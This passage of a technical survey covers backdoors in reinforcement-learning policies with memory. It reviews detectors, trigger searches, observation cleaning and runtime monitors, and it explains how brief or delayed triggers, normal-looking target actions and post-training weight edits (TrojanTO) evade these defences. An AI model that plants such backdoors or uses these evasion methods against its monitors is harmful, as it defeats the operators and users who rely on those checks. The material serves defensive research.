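Together, the 17 detectors made 816 judgments, and 87% were correct. Their accuracy was 84.6% for the 24 agents whose trigger worked every time and 89.5% for the other 24. These two groups are probably the backdoored and clean agents, in which case the detectors missed about 15% of backdoors and wrongly flagged about 11% of clean agents.

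Trigger type may also have affected accuracy, which was 77.2% for the 16 agents with no End Trigger on record and 91.9% for the other 32. The 16 are probably the eight agents with the Room Trigger alone and their eight clean counterparts, so this looks like evidence that backdoors are harder to detect when the agent has to remember the trigger.

Because the errors in this group could be missed backdoors or false alarms, the totals do not show whether the detectors missed the Room Trigger agents more often than the other backdoored agents. Depending on the mix of errors, the detectors missed the Room Trigger agents in 14% to 46% of judgments. At 14%, they would have missed the other backdoored agents slightly more often, in 16% of judgments.

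Among the 32 agents with an End Trigger on record, four accounted for 34 of the 44 errors, and 12 of the 17 detectors were wrong about one of those four. Reese and colleagues list these cases as sensitivity to particular color patterns, but each pattern belongs to only one agent, so some other feature of that agent's training could just as well be the cause.

Network size had a clearer effect, with the detectors right 81.6% of the time on the small networks and 92.4% on the large ones. Reese and colleagues generally expect the opposite, because larger networks have more spare capacity for hiding a backdoor, and an experiment with one fixed dataset supported this expectation. The GRU agents may be too small for spare capacity to matter.

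The agent's reward on the normal task had the largest effect of any property, which raises doubt about what the detectors learned. An agent's reward for the correct object is 1 − 0.9t/T, where t is the number of steps taken and T is the maximum allowed. Ashcraft and colleagues' clean agents averaged 0.91 with the small network and 0.93 with the large one, while their backdoored agents averaged 0.97 with either network. The backdoored agents therefore used about 3% of the allowed steps, compared with 8% to 10% for the clean agents.

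Backdoored agents had to master two tasks before training stopped, so they may have trained for longer than the clean ones. A detector could have told the two groups apart partly by signs of longer training. Accuracy was highest, at 94.9%, for the eight agents with the lowest normal rewards, all of which were probably clean. A fairer test would include clean agents that had trained for as long and moved as efficiently as the backdoored ones.

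### What labeled agents give a detector

NIST, the US standards institute that ran the competition, gave the teams a public training set. Its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) describes the set as agents trained in Colorful Memory, a known percentage of them poisoned with a known trigger. The teams could therefore compare clean and backdoored agents that performed the same task before NIST tested their detectors on the withheld agents.

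A buyer usually has one policy and no labels. The seller may not disclose how the policy was trained, and there may be no clean version to compare it with. Building a training set would mean training many agents, each on hundreds of millions of observations, and half of Ashcraft and colleagues' clean runs did not reach 95% success. A buyer who could train good clean agents for the task would have little reason to buy one. Building the set would also require guessing what kind of trigger and target behavior the attacker chose.

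It is unclear how well a detector would work if the guess were wrong. Reese and colleagues tested detectors built for one TrojAI image-classification round on two other rounds. Many did poorly outside their own round, although the task was similar, and some did better on the public training networks than on withheld ones. But in a smaller experiment with networks that classify pictures of clothing, the weight-based detector scored up to 0.99 even when the training and test triggers differed. Both results concern image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about recurrent policies.

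Later TrojAI rounds released fewer labeled networks, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored example. This is closer to the situation of a buyer, who probably has no backdoored examples.

A detector's warnings are also less reliable when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 policies on a download site are backdoored and a detector has the average error rates from the Colorful Memory round. It would catch eight or nine of the ten but also flag about 104 clean policies, so only about one warning in thirteen would be correct. A warning would give a buyer reason to investigate further, but it would not prove that the policy was backdoored.

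### Searching for moves that make the policy fail

A buyer with a simulator can look for the trigger directly. PolicyCleanse, by Guo and colleagues, does this for two-player games, where the attack by Wang and colleagues uses an opponent's moves as the trigger. The method trains a new opponent only to make the suspect policy fail. It needs the suspect policy's rewards but not its weights, and the policy does not change during the search.

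Each attempt starts with a performing phase, in which the new opponent acts for N steps, 40 in the ant race and 10 in the humanoid games. Its reward at each step is the negative of the suspect policy's reward. An observing phase follows, in which the opponent does nothing for 50 steps while the suspect policy continues to play. The method adds up the suspect policy's rewards R over those steps and reverses the sign:

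R_sum = −Σ R.

A high R_sum means that the policy did badly against an opponent that had stopped acting. In the ant race, R_sum counts as a sign of a backdoor if it exceeds the median of 500 runs against an inactive opponent by about six times their typical deviation. In the humanoid games, the sign is that the suspect policy's humanoid falls over. The new opponent receives a reward of 1,000 if it finds such a sign and −1,000 otherwise, and PPO trains it on this reward.

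The observing phase makes use of persistence. If the target behavior stopped with the trigger, there would be much less to observe once the opponent became inactive. Guo and colleagues found that lengthening this phase improved detection up to 50 steps.

The search space is large. A humanoid's action consists of 17 numbers and an ant's of eight, so ten humanoid actions require 170 numbers and 40 ant actions require 320. But the opponent does not have to reproduce the attacker's trigger exactly. The real triggers were 25 steps long by default, and Guo and colleagues often found different-looking moves that also activated the backdoor.

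### How reliable is PolicyCleanse?

Guo and colleagues searched for triggers in 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of body. Each backdoored agent had a two-layer LSTM with 128 units per layer. Within 2,000 rounds of training, the search found a working trigger from at least 11.6% of random starting conditions for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. It found none for the clean agents. Since one success is enough to flag a policy, repeated searches identified every agent correctly.

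The number of searches a buyer would need is less certain. Guo and colleagues report that three random starts were enough to detect every backdoored agent in one test. But if each start has an 11.6% chance of success and the starts are independent, three would detect only 31% of backdoors, and it would take about 38 to have a 99% chance of detecting one. The test with three starts may have used agents that were easier to detect. The difference matters because a full search took around six hours on a single graphics card.

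The lack of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the clean agents had no memory in any game except Sumo, while all the backdoored agents had LSTMs. The other games therefore don't test whether the search would wrongly flag a clean recurrent policy, which might have unusual weaknesses of its own. In Sumo, the backdoored agents were so fragile that even an untrained opponent's moves could make them fail.

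PolicyCleanse works best when the target behavior does severe damage. Guo and colleagues also tested agents that moved randomly or stood still after the trigger, and the search found their triggers less often because these agents did not lose as reliably. A backdoor would be even harder to find if it reduced performance only slightly or took effect more than 50 steps after the trigger. A backdoor like Yu and colleagues' scheduling attack would also be harder to find, because its seven bad decisions would make up only a small part of the observing phase.

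Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method can design a backdoor to evade it, but argue that this would make the attack weaker and easier to notice.

### Searching with a tree

Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues, looks for the same kind of trigger without training a new opponent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. Each branch of the tree is an opponent's action, and it is promising if the suspect policy's reward falls afterward.

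Since an action is a set of continuous values, the search cannot try every possibility. At each point it sometimes picks a completely random action. Otherwise it picks one from the region closest to the most damaging action so far, so the search gradually concentrates on the dangerous part of the range. It updates the score of an earlier action using the best result found later in that branch:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

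Here s is the current state, a is the opponent's action, and r is the negative of the suspect policy's reward. The next state and action are s′ and a′, and γ makes later results count slightly less. Taking the maximum suits a search for rare triggers because a single disastrous continuation can make the first action look suspicious. The method then replays the worst sequences to check whether they reliably cause a failure.

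Chen and colleagues report a detection success rate above 99% in the humanoid race. In a simulated mobile phone network, where the backdoor was harder to notice, the method raised the detection rate by more than 61.4 percentage points. They caution that the search can't cover every sequence and may miss a rare trigger, and they recommend repeating the search with different random choices.

A tree search would be less efficient on a task like Yang and colleagues' grid world, where rewards come only at the end of a trip. A triggered agent's score would match a normal agent's until then, so the search would have to show the patch at some step and simulate the rest of the trip to detect any effect.

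Chen and colleagues' search can start from any point in a game because they treat the trigger's status as part of the state. But a recurrent policy keeps that status in its hidden state, so a tester who starts mid-game must restore the hidden state as well as the positions of the bodies. If the seller provides only the policy's actions, the tester can rebuild the hidden state by replaying the game's observations from the beginning.

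The same problem affects the second part of Plan2Cleanse, which uses the discovered triggers to protect a policy after deployment. When an opponent's action resembles part of a known trigger, the method briefly simulates several responses and replaces the policy's action with the one that does best in simulation. This raised the win rate in the humanoid race from 35% to 53%, but some of the gain may have come from planning ahead rather than from disabling the backdoor.

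Replacing an action does not erase the policy's memory of the trigger. Chen and colleagues' method returns control to the original policy when the opponent's moves no longer look dangerous. If the trigger has already flipped a latch in the hidden state, the policy could then resume the target behavior.

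## What can a monitor detect once the trigger has gone?

A runtime monitor watches a deployed policy's inputs, internal state or actions. Once the trigger has gone, it can still look for the policy's memory of the trigger or for the target behavior. In the best recent results, a monitor that watched actions caught about 90% of triggered games and raised false alarms in 1% of normal ones. But no published test clearly shows a monitor working on a recurrent policy after a brief trigger has disappeared.

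The car that sees a marked card at step 2 and turns left at step 4 illustrates what each kind of monitor can observe.

| Step | Camera frame | Stored record | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | unusual (card) | changes to 1 | normal |
| 3 | normal | still 1 | normal |
| 4 | normal | still 1 | wrong turn |

An observation monitor can raise an alarm only at step 2, and an action monitor only at step 4, but the hidden state is abnormal the whole time.

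### Watching the observations

Suppose a detector recognizes the trigger in 30% of the frames that contain it. If the trigger appears in only one frame, the detector has a 30% chance of catching it. If the trigger stays for 20 frames and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.7^20, or more than 99.9%.

Neighboring frames look alike, so the detector's errors on them are rarely independent. If it misses a faint patch in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. The chance of detecting a 20-frame trigger at least once is therefore somewhere between 30% and 99.9%, compared with 30% for a one-frame trigger.

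The detector could be made more sensitive, but false alarms also accumulate over frames. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 frames is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%, so an operator who stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt almost one in five normal trips.

Waiting for a second alarm solves this problem for long triggers. Under the same assumptions, two or more false alarms occur in fewer than 2% of 200-frame trips, while a 20-frame trigger sets off at least two alarms 99% of the time. A one-frame trigger can set off only one, so this rule would nearly always miss it.

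### Cleaning the observations

A defense can also remove the trigger from the observation before the policy receives it, without deciding whether there is an attack. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) projects each observation onto a "safe subspace", the directions in which observations normally vary. The defense estimates these directions from a small number of interactions in an environment without triggers.

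For example, suppose two sensors always give the same reading in normal operation, such as (3, 3). The safe subspace is then the line on which the two readings are equal. A trigger that adds 1 to the first reading and subtracts 1 from the second produces (4, 2). Projecting this point onto the line replaces both readings with their average, which restores (3, 3). But a trigger that adds 1 to both readings produces (4, 4), which is already on the line, so projection leaves it unchanged.

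The guarantee therefore assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. If it does, the cleaned policy comes within ε of the best possible value, provided that the number of clean interactions is on the order of

D / ((1 − γ)^4 ε²).

Here D is the number of values in an observation and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Tasks with distant rewards need a high γ, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of interactions required for the guarantee by 10,000. Fewer interactions may be enough in practice.

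An attacker can choose a trigger that breaks the assumption. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested the method in Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall. The projection removed a white square in the corner of the screen, as Bharti and colleagues had found. It did not remove a trigger consisting of one missing tile, because missing tiles are normal in the game.

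The projection can also damage normal observations. When Yu and colleagues tested it for comparison with BehaviorGuard, it lowered the agent's average Breakout score from 445 to 212 without the trigger and raised it from 33 to 221 with the trigger.

### Why later cleaning is too late

If the projection removes the trigger at the step when it appears, it protects a recurrent policy as well as a memoryless one, because the trigger never enters the hidden state. Once the trigger reaches the hidden state, cleaning later observations doesn't help.

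A defense that cleans observations changes only o_t in the update rule h_t = g(h_{t−1}, o_t), while the record of the trigger is in h_{t−1}. The later observations contain no trigger, so a perfect cleaning method would leave them unchanged. The policy would then receive the same inputs and choose the same actions as it would without the defense.

This makes a single miss much more harmful. Suppose the cleaning method removes the trigger from 99% of frames, with independent errors, and the attacker shows the trigger for 20 frames. A memoryless policy then takes about one bad action every five attacks. A recurrent policy that latches after one frame has an 18% chance of receiving at least one frame with the trigger intact, and it then pursues the attacker's goal for the rest of the episode. A longer trigger is easier to detect but gives the attacker more chances to get past the cleaning.

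Imperfect cleaning may also leave a weak remnant of the trigger in several frames. A latch can respond to a weak input that lasts, so remnants that are harmless individually could together flip it. The guarantee does not rule this out, because it assumes the policy's response to an observation changes gradually, without jumping at a threshold.

*Recover Triggered States* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2023) replaces suspicious observations instead of projecting all of them. A network predicts the next state from the previous state and the agent's action. If the actual state is too far from the prediction, the policy receives the prediction instead. Chen, Gong and colleagues trained the network on 50,000 steps of the backdoored agent's behavior in a clean environment.

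The network learns to match both the next state and the action the policy would take in it. Matching the action matters because a small error in the predicted state can cause a large change in the action. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one agent scored 2,994 without an attack and 998 when the trigger appeared for one step in every 20. A network trained only to match states raised the score to 2,214, and one trained to match both states and actions raised it to 3,113.

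The difference was larger when the trigger lasted two steps in a row. The agent then scored 64 without protection, 679 with the simpler predictor and 3,085 with the full one. At the second step, the network starts from its own earlier prediction, so its errors accumulate. This suggests the method works best against brief triggers, which is encouraging for defending against persistent backdoors, since their triggers can be brief. But the agent in this test chose its actions from the current state, so Chen and colleagues did not test whether the method keeps a trigger out of a recurrent policy's memory.

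The method has to act at the moment the trigger appears. Afterwards the prediction and the observation agree again, even while the agent is misbehaving, because the prediction takes the agent's action into account. If the car turns left at the junction, the network predicts the road to the yard, and the camera shows that road. The method also needs predictable surroundings. In the grid world of Yang and colleagues, new holes constantly come into the agent's small field of view, so an unexpected patch would not stand out much.

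Cleaning can still work after the trigger has gone if the policy's history consists of observations rather than a hidden state. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) applies Bharti and colleagues' projection to programs that control mobile phone networks. The policy receives eight measurements from each of the last 20 steps, and the defense cleans this whole window before every decision. If the defense misses a trigger at one step, it can therefore still remove it at a later one, and any trigger it never removes leaves the policy's input after 20 steps.

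Uddin and colleagues tested the projection on four attacks, with the trigger confined to the directions it discards. The projection restored the policy's full performance with as few as eight clean samples. But as they moved the trigger into the directions of normal variation, performance recovered less and less, and the accompanying detector did no better than chance.

### Watching the internal state

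The hidden state could reveal a trigger that an input monitor missed. Yang and colleagues propose watching an LSTM's internal values and, if they move into an abnormal range, either warning the user or automatically resetting them. They base this on the step responses they found in backdoored agents, but did not build or test the monitor.

If a backdoor acted only after a delay, such a monitor would have time to detect it. The car's record is already wrong at step 3, when its observation and action are both normal, so this monitor could raise an alarm that a monitor of actions could not. The operator could then stop the car before the junction.

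The main difficulty is deciding what counts as abnormal. Yang and colleagues' agents have 192 hidden and cell values. If the normal range for each value covers 99% of clean steps, then on average about two values will be out of range at any clean step. The monitor would have to ignore brief departures and look for values that stay out of range, but clean agents may also need to hold values for many steps.

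A monitor that checks each value separately could also miss a record made up of ordinary values in an unusual combination. To catch it, the monitor might have to learn which combinations are normal at each stage of the task, which would require clean runs covering most of the situations the agent will meet.

### What a reset costs

Resetting the whole hidden state erases the record of the trigger along with everything else in the agent's memory. In Ashcraft and colleagues' ball-and-key task, an agent that loses its memory in the corridor can only guess which object to pick.

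False alarms would therefore lower a clean agent's success rate. If the monitor has the 18% false-alarm rate from the earlier example and every reset happens in the corridor, the rate would fall from 100% to about 91%. After a correct alarm, the backdoored agent would still pick the wrong object half the time, instead of every time, because the reset cannot restore its memory of the right one.

An empty memory does less harm in the grid world, because the user's destination is always in the same corner. The agent would probably head there by default, but it might walk back into a dead end it had just left.

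The monitor could instead reset only the abnormal units, but the rest of the network may restore their abnormal values. Suppose that two units jointly store the record and that each updates to tanh(h₁ + h₂). Both rest at about 0.96. If the monitor sets one of them to 0, both are at 0.74 after one step, 0.90 after two and 0.95 after three. To erase the record, the monitor would have to find and reset the whole group.

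A better repair might be for the monitor to restore the last hidden state from before the anomaly and replay the later observations, with a prediction in place of the suspicious frame. The agent would keep its memory of the ball or key. The monitor would have to store the hidden state at every step, but this would take little space, because even the larger ball-and-key network passes on only 512 hidden values per step. The monitor would also have to identify when the anomaly began. No study has tested this kind of repair.

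Automatic resets also create a new vulnerability. An attacker who finds an event that sets off the alarm can use it to erase the agent's memory whenever they like, whether or not the policy has a backdoor.

### An activation detector without memory

The closest test of internal monitoring used a network without recurrence. Vyas and colleagues trained a convolutional network with PPO on Ashcraft and Karra's lava grid, using the cross-shaped trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent and a clean one both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes.

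The detector first records the activity of 64 units in the part of the network that chooses actions, over 10,000 episodes without the trigger. It then sets a low and a high cutoff for each unit, for example the values that bound the middle 96% of its activity. During deployment, it counts how many activations fall outside their cutoffs and marks the episode as abnormal if the count is too high.

The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones, which is a good result for a simple method that needs no example of the trigger to set its cutoffs. But Vyas and colleagues compared nine pairs of cutoffs and up to 80 limits on the count, and needed triggered episodes to see which combination worked best. A defender without such episodes might choose a worse combination, although most of the cutoff pairs had an AUC above 0.95.

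The lava cross stays in place, so the test does not cover a trigger that disappears. In a policy without recurrence, the activations would return to normal as soon as the trigger left the input, and the detector would find nothing. A recurrent policy's activations could remain abnormal for much longer, which might make the same method more effective. But they would also vary more in clean episodes because they depend on the agent's history.

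### Watching the actions

Falling reward is a simple sign of misbehavior, but it can come too late. Guo and colleagues needed about 40 steps to recognize a losing policy from its rewards, and Wang and colleagues' policy lost an average Sumo match in about as many. Many deployed agents also receive no reward signal that a monitor could read.

Two methods from 2026 therefore look for unusual actions. BehaviorGuard, published in May, compares the policy's action probabilities with their usual values. PolicyGuard, published in June, analyzes each action together with the observations and actions that preceded it.

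### How BehaviorGuard works

BehaviorGuard starts with runs in a clean environment. For each action k, it records the average probability μ_k that the policy assigns to the action and the standard deviation σ_k. At each step t of deployment, it calculates a behavioral drift score from the current probabilities p_{t,k}:

BDS_t = ½ Σ_k ((p_{t,k} − μ_k) / (σ_k + ε))²,

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

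Suppose a policy has three actions with average probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. If the current probabilities are 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08, the score is 0.25. If they change to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score rises to about 112.

A step counts as abnormal if its score is higher than 95% of the scores in the clean runs. About one clean step in 20 therefore counts as abnormal, so BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five abnormal steps in a row. If steps were independent, five clean steps in a row would all be abnormal about three times in ten million. The real rate is higher because a clean agent in an unusual situation tends to stay in it for a while.

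From the fifth step on, BehaviorGuard replaces the policy's action half the time with the action that was most common at the same step in the clean runs. This needs very little computation, but the replacement doesn't depend on where the agent is. In a grid with randomly placed holes, the most common move at step 14 could lead into a hole.

The waiting period limits how well BehaviorGuard can stop short attacks. In the scheduling attack with a seven-step timer, the policy would always carry out the first four bad decisions and, on average, half of the last three. BehaviorGuard would therefore prevent only 1.5 of the seven on average, even if it recognized every one as abnormal.

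BehaviorGuard tests whether a whole run is suspicious by combining the average drift score with the share of steps that have rare scores. In two-player games, an opponent's behavior makes even a clean policy's actions vary, so BehaviorGuard also includes how abruptly the density of the scores changes between consecutive steps.

### What BehaviorGuard detected

Yu and colleagues tested the method on Kiourti and colleagues' patch triggers in four Atari games, Wang and colleagues' attack in three two-player games, and several other attacks. The AUC was above 0.90 in the Atari games. Each two-player test used 1,000 normal and 1,000 triggered games, with the cutoff set so that 1% of normal games caused a false alarm.

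| Game | Triggered games detected, without the third measure | Triggered games detected, full method | Victim's wins: no trigger → trigger → trigger with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 92% | 48.7% → 18.3% → 50.2% |
| Sumo | 45% | 88% | 33.0% → 15.9% → 37.0% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 50% | 90% | 49.9% → 18.8% → 50.8% |

The detection rates are high, and the third measure clearly helps. It is harder to explain how a list of typical actions restored the victim's full winning rate, since a humanoid's next movement has to suit its present position. The drift score also requires a finite list of actions, whereas joint movements in these games are continuous. Yu and colleagues name continuous actions as future work and don't explain how they calculated the score here.

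BehaviorGuard is a fast monitor. In four Atari games, it needed about 19 minutes of preparation, and 1,000 episodes then took 16.2 minutes, compared with 13.8 minutes without it. Bharti and colleagues' projection took 1.3 hours for the same number of episodes.

These experiments only partly address persistence. Yu and colleagues do not state which victim networks they used, but the two-player tests may well include recurrent policies, since Wang and colleagues' original victim is an LSTM. The results do not distinguish detections during the trigger from detections after it.

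In another attack, which comes closer to this case, a patch moves clockwise around the four corners of an Atari game screen in four consecutive steps, and the agent then carries out the target actions. BehaviorGuard restored about 98% of the lost performance, which shows that it can handle behavior that begins when a sequence is complete. The paper gives no duration for the target actions, so the result does not show how long the behavior can outlast the trigger. If the victim received the usual stack of four frames, its input would also have contained the entire sequence when the target actions began.

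### How PolicyGuard works

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) measures how unfamiliar each step is. It assumes the defender can see the policy's observations and actions but not its weights or action probabilities.

The defender runs the suspect policy for 20,000 episodes in a clean environment. A GRU network turns each step's observation and action, together with everything before them, into a vector. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction, then learns to predict the final reward from these vectors. The uncertainty is higher for steps that don't resemble those in the clean episodes.

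The model's uncertainty about a new step grows with the step's distance from the reference points. In a simplified case with one reference point and no correction term, the uncertainty is 1 − e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the new step and the reference point in units of the model's length scale. The uncertainty is about 0.22 when d is 0.5 and 0.98 when d is 2. PolicyGuard uses hundreds of reference points in its two-player games, and a step is unfamiliar if it is far from all of them.

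The model needs complete episodes, but during deployment the current episode is unfinished, so PolicyGuard attaches endings from recorded clean episodes to the history so far. It calculates the uncertainty of the current step with each ending, discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results, and averages the rest. About 64 endings are enough. The method can score each step as it happens, without waiting for five abnormal actions.

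Because the monitor's own GRU keeps a history, it could detect some errors that BehaviorGuard would miss. In the ball-and-key task, a clean agent turns left in some episodes and right in others, so neither turn is unusual in itself. BehaviorGuard compares action probabilities with their overall averages and would have no basis for flagging the wrong turn. A monitor that stored which object was in the first room could detect that the turn did not match it. The GRU would have to learn to keep that information, and Guo and Huang did not test a task of this kind.

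### What PolicyGuard detected

Guo and Huang tested the method on patch triggers in three Atari games, where the AUC for individual steps averaged 0.856, and on Wang and colleagues' attack in four two-player games, where it averaged 0.859. The lowest score, 0.766, was for the ant race. The averages were slightly higher for "hard-coded" attacks, in which a program switches to a separate losing policy when the trigger appears.

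PolicyGuard reports false-alarm rates only for a newer attack on two Atari games. Its detector caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps in both. An operator who reacted to every alarm would interrupt a normal game about once every ten steps.

If the behavior lasts, the monitor can combine several steps. The table uses the Pong rates and assumes that they stay the same throughout the behavior and that errors are independent. The monitor examines steps in separate blocks and raises an alarm when enough steps in a block look suspicious.

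| Rule | Behavior detected | False alarm in 200 normal steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 suspicious step | 75% | almost certain |
| 3 of 4 steps | 74% | 17% |
| 4 of 6 steps | 84% | 4% |
| 6 of 10 steps | 93% | 0.3% |

Waiting for more steps improves both numbers, though the real improvement would be smaller than in the table because errors on neighboring steps tend to repeat. Waiting also gives the attack more time. Guo and Huang found that backdoored agents typically need at least 7 harmful steps in a row to fail in the Atari games and 10 in the two-player games. The ten-step rule could therefore detect the attack too late in Pong.

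PolicyGuard was tested on convolutional victims in the Atari games and on both memoryless and LSTM victims in the two-player games. The published results do not separate the latter two, so its accuracy on recurrent victims alone is unknown.

Guo and Huang did not test detection after the trigger had gone. They scored only the first four steps after the trigger began to take effect, and they apparently kept it active until the game ended. A high score could therefore reflect the unusual observation, the unusual action or both. After a brief trigger ended, a monitor would have to rely on the action and on any information about the trigger that its own GRU had retained.

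They also tried to build an attack that evades PolicyGuard. In two of the games, they made the target actions resemble normal ones until their uncertainty matched that of clean steps. The backdoor then took hold only when more than 40% of the training games contained the trigger, and by then the victim played worse and was easier to detect. This is good evidence that attacks that make an agent fall over or lose are hard to hide from PolicyGuard. It may not apply to an attacker who wants the agent to pursue a different goal competently, because each movement toward the wrong corner could be normal.

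### Does persistence help the attacker or the defender?

Whether the shorter trigger or the longer-lasting behavior matters more depends on how many abnormal actions the monitor can observe before the harm is done.

Suppose an input monitor detects the trigger in 30% of the frames that contain it, and an action monitor detects the target behavior in 10% of the steps that show it. The table gives the chance of at least one detection, again assuming independent errors.

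| Backdoor | Frames with trigger | Steps with target behavior | Input monitor | Action monitor | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 20 | 20 | 99.9% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| Persistent | 1 | 40 | 30% | 98.5% | 99% |
| Delayed, one wrong action | 1 | 1 | 30% | 10% | 37% |

The input monitor largely misses the persistent backdoor, but the action monitor compensates. Detection within the 40 steps is useful only if the operator can still prevent the harm. On a long delivery trip, a warning after ten wrong steps leaves time to turn back. In a Sumo match or a car crash, a warning in the last steps may come too late, so detection is useful only in the first few.

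The delayed backdoor keeps both advantages, since its trigger and its behavior are both brief. The car needs to make only one wrong turn and may then drive normally along the wrong road, so a rule that waits for five abnormal actions would never react to that turn.

A monitor that looks for runs of bad decisions can also miss rare behavior, even if the policy remembers the trigger for a long time. One unusual job could trigger a scheduling policy to delay only one customer's jobs from then on. If that customer sends one job in 200, the bad decisions are too far apart to form a run. The monitor could add up weak evidence over thousands of jobs, but false alarms would accumulate too, and by then the customer's jobs would have been delayed several times.

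These attacks do less visible damage, which may limit their use. They are also harder to train, since the network must remember the trigger but behave normally until the right moment. Ashcraft and colleagues' ball-and-key agents did this over the length of a corridor. The 2026 action monitors were not tested on similar attacks, so their results apply mainly to attacks that cause immediate and continuous failure.

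### Finding the cause afterwards

An operator who notices a wrong action still has to find its cause, and a delay between the trigger and the action makes this harder. At the junction, the latest camera frame shows nothing unusual, and a log of only recent frames may no longer include the card.

With a full log, the operator can search for the trigger systematically by replaying the recorded observations through a copy of the policy, replacing one frame at a time with an ordinary or predicted one. If replacing frame 12 changes the later action back to normal, that frame probably contained the trigger or part of it. A 200-step episode takes at most 200 replays, which is quick for a small network. If the trigger is a sequence of four events and the policy needs all of them, replacing any one should be enough to reveal it.

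The search is harder if the trigger stayed in view. When a policy can latch after any of 20 frames, replacing one leaves 19 others that have the same effect, so the operator has to replace whole stretches. The operator could also mistake a normal task cue for the trigger. In the ball-and-key task, replacing the frames that show the ball would change a clean agent's choice too, so the operator would have to check whether the original action was wrong for the task, given everything the agent had observed.

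Such logs take little storage for small agents. An Atari-style grayscale image of 84 × 84 pixels takes about 7 kilobytes, so an hour at 30 frames per second takes about 760 megabytes uncompressed. High-resolution cameras on a fleet of robots would produce far more data, and an operator might keep only the last few minutes.

If the trigger appeared before the log begins, the operator needs the policy's hidden state from the start of the log to reproduce the behavior. Replaying the log from that state repeats the wrong action, but replacing the recorded frames may never correct it, because the state already contains information about the trigger.

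## Does the behavior carry over to transformer policies with a fixed context window?

A transformer policy can continue the target behavior after the trigger has left the current observation, but in the only direct test it did so for at most 15 steps. The policy's input covered the last 20 steps, so it still contained the trigger throughout. The behavior could in principle outlast the window, because the input also contains the policy's own recent actions, but nobody has tested this.

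### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned reinforcement learning into a prediction task. Their method is a form of offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded runs without letting it act in the environment. Each run becomes a sequence of three kinds of item:

R̂_1, s_1, a_1, R̂_2, s_2, a_2, …

Here s_t is the state the agent observed, a_t is the action it took, and R̂_t is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from step t to the end of the run. The network learns to predict each action from the items before it. For continuous actions, training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted action and the recorded one. Training therefore never maximizes reward, and rewards affect it only through the return-to-go.

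In deployment, the user sets the first return-to-go to the score the policy should achieve. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes the usual practice of setting it above the highest possible score to prompt better actions. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the return-to-go, adds the new state and action to the sequence, and discards everything older than K steps. Chen, Lu and colleagues used K = 20 for the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

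The network receives each item as a vector, or token. The input has 3K − 1 tokens because the policy has not yet chosen its current action (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Decision ConvFormer*). With K = 20, the input contains 20 returns-to-go, 20 states and 19 past actions.

Attention lets the network look things up in this input. For each token i, it computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The output at position i is a weighted average of the values at that position and earlier ones:

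z_i = Σ_j softmax_j(⟨q_i, k_j⟩) · v_j.

The score ⟨q_i, k_j⟩ is high when the query matches the key, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the query for the current state scores 8 against the token containing the trigger and 0 against each of the other 58 tokens. The trigger's token gets e^8 / (e^8 + 58), or 98%, of the weight. This share is the same whether the trigger appeared one step ago or 15, as long as the scores don't change. A trace of the trigger in an LSTM, by contrast, may fade at every step.

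Transformers can learn to find a single past event. In one of Chen, Lu and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in a third. With the whole episode in its window, the model succeeded 94.6% of the time after training on 10,000 random runs. A version that also predicted the return concentrated its attention weights around the moments when the agent picked up the key and reached the door.

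The network recalculates everything from the window at each step and passes no hidden state to the next. *Decision Titan* (2026) still lists the window's size as a limitation of the design.

### Adding a backdoor to a finished model

*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attacks policies of this kind after training. The attacker might download a public model, alter it and upload it again, or might be an employee with access to a company's model. The attack doesn't require the original training data. Ten recorded runs, about 0.3% of the average dataset in the experiments, are enough, and the attacker can collect them by running the policy.

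The trigger is a particular set of values for three of the robot's sensor readings, and the target behavior is a fixed action, such as setting every motor command to its maximum. The attack has three parts:

- The attacker keeps only the longer runs, on the assumption that they show successful behavior.
- In each batch of training data, the attacker makes a copy and puts the trigger into a single randomly chosen step. One part of the training error pushes the policy toward the target action at that step, while another preserves its normal actions on the unaltered batch.
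- The attacker alternates between adjusting the trigger's values and adjusting the network's weights, so that each suits the other. Halfway through, the trigger is fixed and only the weights continue to change.

Poisoning one step at a time matches how the attacker later uses the trigger. When Dai and colleagues instead put the trigger into every state of the poisoned batch, average attack success fell from 0.719 to 0.528. Without the alternation, it fell to 0.507.

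When Dai and colleagues varied the reward recorded with the target action, neither attack success nor normal performance changed much in Hopper or Walker2d, as one would expect from a policy that learns by imitation. Yang and colleagues' recurrent agent learned its second goal from a switch in rewards, but an attacker has to change the recorded actions to teach a Decision Transformer a second goal.

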